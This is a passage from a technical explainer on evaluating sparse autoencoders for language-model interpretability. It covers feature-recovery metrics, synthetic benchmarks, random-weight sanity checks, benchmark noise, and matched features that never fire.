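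- *Best-match cosine similarity* is a true feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the SAE's decoder directions. The share of true features above a cutoff, such as 0.8, is a coverage score with a complete list of concepts.
- *MCC* here means the mean correlation coefficient, not the yes-or-no correlation described earlier. Researchers pair SAE features with true features one to one so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then average over the pairs. They ignore minus signs.
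- *Uniqueness* finds the closest true feature for each SAE feature, then divides the number of different true features found by the number of SAE features.
- *F1* treats each SAE feature as a detector of its closest true feature, then averages the scores over the SAE features.

Suppose the true features are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The SAE has learned (1, 0, 0) twice, and its third feature is (0, 0.6, 0.8). This third feature mixes the other two true features, which are equally common and never occur together, and it fires when either is present.

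| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average best match | (1 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.80 |
| Share recovered, cutoff 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| MCC | (1 + 0 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.60 |
| Uniqueness | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| F1 | (1 + 1 + 0.67) / 3 | 0.89 |

Only one true feature has a proper match, yet F1 is 0.89. F1 averages over the SAE's features, so a duplicate counts as a second success and a missing true feature doesn't count. MCC also leaves out missing features when the SAE has fewer features than there are true ones, because it uses only one pair per SAE feature. If an SAE had 4,096 features that each perfectly matched a different one of 16,384 true features, MCC and F1 would both be 1, but coverage would be 25%.

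### High explained variance, few true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 true features in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present in each activation. They gave every SAE 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match the data exactly. In one version of the data, all the true features were equally common, and in the other, their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 316,000.

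| SAE | True features recovered, equal frequencies | True features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match above 0.8 in the BatchTopK dictionary. With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71%. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65%, so a researcher could not tell from a figure of 71% that more than nine tenths of the true features were missing.

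The features that the SAEs recovered were almost all among the most frequent, which helps account for the high explained variance. In the unequal data, the most frequent 8% of true features produce about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% produce nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of what occurs while missing most of the features. Templeton and colleagues' frequency rule would put the threshold near one activation in 3,200, which about 54% of these true features exceed. TopK recovered a share fairly close to that, but the other types recovered far less.

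TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the data contained the information needed to find the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its fixed limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

Their data was also very crowded. If every feature present has a strength of 1, and an encoder looks for each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, the other features present add noise with a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 absent features would then score above 1 by chance, twice the number of features present. An SAE's simple encoder would therefore have difficulty identifying which features were present, even if its decoder had learned every direction correctly.

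### A benchmark with related features

*SynthSAEBench* uses a larger and less crowded space, with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 present at once. The corresponding noise is about √(34/768), or 0.21, so almost no absent feature would register as strongly as a present one. The benchmark uses 768 dimensions so that its true features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

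The true features are also related to one another, as concepts in language are. About two thirds of them (10,880) belong to 128 trees. Each tree starts with one general feature, which branches into four more specific ones, and the branching repeats for two more levels. A specific feature can occur only if its parent does, and features that share a parent never occur together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. There are also weak random correlations between features.

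The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, because a real dictionary probably also has fewer features than the language model does. The developers trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88. For comparison, supervised probes trained on the activations to detect the 4,096 most frequent true features had an average F1 of 0.97.

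The gap shows that the activations contain information the SAEs don't isolate in single features, but it may overstate how much worse the SAEs are. The developers tuned a separate cutoff for each probe to maximize F1, but counted an SAE feature as firing at any strength above zero. The probes' average also includes all of the 4,096 most frequent true features, while the SAE's average includes only those that its own features match.

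*Matching Pursuit* SAEs show especially clearly that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features. This type of SAE selects its features one at a time. After each selection, it subtracts what that feature explains and looks for the direction that best fits the remainder. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance than any other type but had poor MCC and F1. Reducing the number of dimensions, which made the true features overlap more, raised their explained variance but lowered their MCC and F1. The selection procedure was evidently using accidental overlaps between true features to reconstruct the activations.

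Synthetic tests are easier than real ones in that every true feature is a single direction. *SynthSAEBench*'s documentation argues that there is little reason to expect an SAE that fails under these conditions to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence than failure, since the developers acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has or how closely they are related, and that real activations may have properties nobody has thought to include. The synthetic data is already known to omit the curves and surfaces described earlier.

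### Why Matryoshka SAEs fail one test and win the other

Matryoshka SAEs recovered less than a tenth of the true features in one study and led on recovery in the other. The two tests differ in almost every way that could matter:

| | Test with 3,200 true features | Test with 16,384 true features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features per true feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Cosine similarity of a true feature with its nearest neighbor | About 0.36 | About 0.15 |
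| Relations between true features | None | Trees and correlations |
| Rarest true feature | 1 in 316,000 activations | 1 in 2,000 activations |
| True L0 | 20 | 34 |
| L0 of the SAEs | 20 | 15–45 |
| Main measure | Share of all true features recovered | MCC and F1 |

*Data structure* is the most obvious explanation. Matryoshka training is meant to prevent absorption, but the 3,200 features are independent, so there is nothing to absorb and the nested portions only add a constraint. BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which have no nested portions, failed about as badly, so nesting probably wasn't the main problem.

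In *SynthSAEBench*, the general features at the top of the trees are more common than the specific ones below them, which suits Matryoshka SAEs because they put broad features first. The match may be closer than it would be in a real model, because the three smaller nested portions of the SAE contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features, the same as the numbers of true features in the top three levels of the trees. But Matryoshka SAEs also led on deeper trees with only two branches at each step, so the matching sizes can't fully explain their lead.

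The effect of a dictionary's width on its score depends on the measure. A dictionary with 4,096 features for 16,384 true ones must leave out most of them, but neither MCC nor F1 penalizes this, so it scores well if the features it has are clean. The other study's measure requires a match for every true feature, however rare.

*L0* is a less likely cause. The SAEs in the first study had exactly the true L0, and those in the second did well at values somewhat below it. At an L0 of 15, Matryoshka SAEs lost much of their advantage because of the dead features mentioned earlier, though calculating a revival loss separately for each nested portion reduced the problem.

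Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on the *SynthSAEBench* data. They measured recovery by the average best-match cosine similarity:

| SAE | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
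| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last at both settings, even though this data has the trees that should favor them, so data structure can't be the only reason the studies disagree. The researchers kept the training settings from their first experiment, while the benchmark's developers had tuned theirs. The paper doesn't state the width of its dictionaries, which may also have differed. If the average covers all 16,384 true features, 4,096 SAE features couldn't reach a recovery of 0.83, because a feature shared equally among four perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each. Neither study isolates the cause. The benchmark's developers didn't test plain TopK, so its strong results come from only one team's experiments.

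This run also complicates the case against explained variance, because at an L0 of 20 it ranks the four SAE types in the same order as recovery does. Explained variance can sometimes identify the better of two SAEs, but it doesn't show how high their recovery is. The Matryoshka SAE had an explained variance of 0.77 but a recovery of only 0.31.

### Random parts that score almost as well

On real activations, nobody can calculate recovery. Korznikov and colleagues instead asked whether the usual scores would expose an SAE that had been prevented from learning properly. They trained three kinds of restricted SAE:

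- A *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions throughout training. The encoder learns when to use them.
- A *frozen encoder* keeps its random encoder rows. Training adjusts only the thresholds for firing and the decoder directions.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of web text, the restricted SAEs scored very close to ordinary trained SAEs on the main measures. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing.

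In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature based on the text that activates it most strongly. A second copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.50. Probing is the one-feature version of SAEBench's original concept test.

Causal editing changes one fact about something while leaving others alone. The researchers encode a word such as "Paris", replace some of its feature strengths with those for "Tokyo", and let the model continue. After a successful edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. A learned mask selects which features to replace, so the test doesn't require one feature per fact.

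No single restricted SAE produced all three headline scores. These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
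| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did well on probing but badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. The trained SAE had a clearer advantage with five features than with one. It was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for editing, across two models, three layers and two types of SAE. Each version had only three seeds, so a gap that isn't significant may still be real.

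Some of the close editing scores mean little. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that changed nothing would score 0.50. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. The edits barely worked for any SAE in these two cases, so the test couldn't distinguish between the SAEs.

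Usage also did little to distinguish the trained SAEs from those with random parts. Only 0.1% of features were dead (firing on fewer than one token in a million) in the trained SAEs, compared with 0.5% with a frozen decoder and 1% with a frozen encoder.

### What the restricted SAEs can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore give any feature a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any useful direction. By contrast, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

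Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has essentially no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true feature. That rules out close alignment but leaves room for substantial learning. When they raised the minimum cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which cuts the free component to about 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The decoder's freedom to move therefore explains only part of these scores.

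The encoder is the more important source of learning, and it trains freely whether the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen. A feature's encoder can learn to fire on a real concept even if its decoder direction is random. The interpretability and probing tests use only when features fire, so they can't detect a bad decoder.

Chanin demonstrated this by altering a published Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features. One version had its decoder directions shuffled among the features, so each feature fired as before but added the wrong direction. Another had random weights throughout, with a threshold that kept L0 the same.

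| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, SAEBench's original datasets, five features | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

These runs used a reduced version of the tests, so the scores are comparable only with one another. Shuffling the decoder made no difference to either probing test or to interpretability. Making everything random lowered all four scores, along with the two other SAEBench scores that Chanin checked. The benchmarks can therefore be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one, though a random SAE's probing score of 0.75 might look respectable without this baseline.

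The frozen encoder comes closest to the all-random case, since each of its features responds to a random direction. It had the lowest one-feature probing score in the earlier table, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. The experiments are therefore good evidence that these scores can't be used to verify a dictionary's directions, but weaker evidence that ordinary SAEs fail to learn concepts.

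Korznikov and colleagues offer a stronger hypothesis, that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction with directions close to their random starting points. In one JumpReLU run, most directions had barely moved after 5% of training, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. However, the published measurements of movement stop at 10% of training, so the directions could change considerably after that even though reconstruction improves only slightly.

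Another control randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained models. These SAEs had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models. The conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits this finding to "many settings". A random model's activations still depend on its input words, so an SAE can find features for particular words. Such features may be easy to describe but reveal nothing about what a trained model has learned.

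Tests on a well-chosen list of concepts can do better. In the chess experiments described earlier, coverage of the board was much lower for a model with random weights. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* applied a similar check to SAEs on an image model. Scores for matching features to labeled concepts dropped sharply when the researchers substituted an untrained SAE or random activations. Among the measures they compared, only these matching scores and TAPAScore passed the check.

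### How reliable the benchmarks are

Even a score that measures the right thing can be too noisy to compare similar SAEs. Chanin ran SAEBench's tests five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features, changing only the tests' random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

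before the gap is unlikely to be noise. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the 95% cutoff when five runs supply the estimate of s. For the original one-feature probing test, s is 0.009, which gives 0.035.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing, original 35 tasks, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
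| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The scores of 0.69 and 0.72 come from the original one-feature probing test. If each had come from a single run, the gap of 0.03 would have been too small to establish that the trained SAE was better.

The last two tests in the table have more serious problems. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a shortcut for recognizing a profession. The test then switches off the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains a separate classifier for each of several professions, switches off the features most important for one profession, and measures whether that classifier's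 performance drops more than the others'.

SCR and TPP scores can both get worse as an SAE trains. Chanin saved copies of four SAEs during 1.5 billion tokens of training and tested each copy. When the tests switched off 500 features, both scores declined for all four SAEs. With the standard setting of 10 features, SCR still declined for two of the four, while TPP improved. Reconstruction steadily improved during training, but someone relying on SCR could conclude that training was damaging the dictionary.

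To check the tests against true recovery, Chanin created versions of them for *SynthSAEBench* and applied them to 35 SAEs. Rank correlations with MCC were close to zero for TPP at 10 features and −0.64 for SCR at 500. At the standard setting, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.65, but a perfect dictionary, with the true directions and exact strengths, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On another synthetic dataset, where features fired 1.5 times as often, SCR's correlation with MCC among five trained SAEs was −0.10. Chanin recommends against using either test.

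Probing did much better. For true features that an SAE of this width should be able to learn, its rank correlation with MCC ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the kind of task and the number of features the probe could use. But when the probe could use 16 features, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy at detecting a single true feature, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore get a nearly perfect probing score even if many of its directions are inaccurate.

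Chanin preferred the version with 113 datasets because its scores had little noise, improved steadily during training and clearly separated BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs. The synthetic check used tasks made for the check, so it supports the general method but not these particular datasets.

To test smaller differences, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the other three were causal editing and the 113-dataset test with one feature and with five. On SAEBench's original one-feature test, each set of seeds produced a different winner, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner largely by chance.

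### Matching features that never fire

The recovery measures themselves have a weakness, because they mostly compare decoder directions. An SAE can contain the right direction without using it at the right time. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on a tiny model that compresses 32 inputs into 8 dimensions. The model represented 22 of them well and dropped the other 10. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on its activations, each with 128 features, then took these steps:

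1. For each of the 22 true features, find the SAE feature with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring minus signs.
2. Present inputs in which only that true feature is present.
3. Set the matching SAE feature to zero and measure the change in the model's output.

In the worse of the two SAEs (k = 13), removing the matched SAE feature had no effect for 17 of the 22 true features (77%), because it had never fired on those inputs. According to the detailed results, only one of these 17 matches passed the 0.90 cutoff, although the paper's abstract describes them as having passed it. A coverage score would already have rejected the other 16 as poor matches.

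A second run with tighter control of randomness gives a fairer estimate. In the worse SAE, 18 true features had a match above 0.90, and 3 of those matches (17%) never fired. In the better SAE, with k = 4, all 22 true features had a match, and 2 of those matches (9%) never fired. These rates come from one training run per SAE. In the earlier runs, the worse configuration recovered only 11% of the true features on average, so the counts can vary widely.

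All five silent matches occurred because the small model had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. True features 1 and 8, for instance, had a cosine similarity of −0.9998. The better SAE had learned one feature for this pair, which fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8, because an SAE feature can't have a negative strength. Since the matching ignored the minus sign, this SAE feature counted as a nearly perfect match for both.

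A rule requiring a positive cosine similarity would have rejected these matches. Korznikov and colleagues use such a rule, but the MCC in *SynthSAEBench* ignores the sign. Ignoring it should matter little in that benchmark, because the true features are nearly perpendicular and almost opposite pairs should be extremely rare.

The silent features were still useful for control. When Bal forced the shared feature to a negative value, which it never takes on its own, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. The direction was right for steering the model, but monitoring the feature would never have revealed feature 8.

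Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published GPT-2 dictionary, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't. Only seven concepts had a match above a looser cutoff of 0.5, and one of those matches never fired. One SAE feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The dictionary may lack separate features for these concepts, but with so few prompts per concept, the estimated directions could also share something unrelated to the subject.
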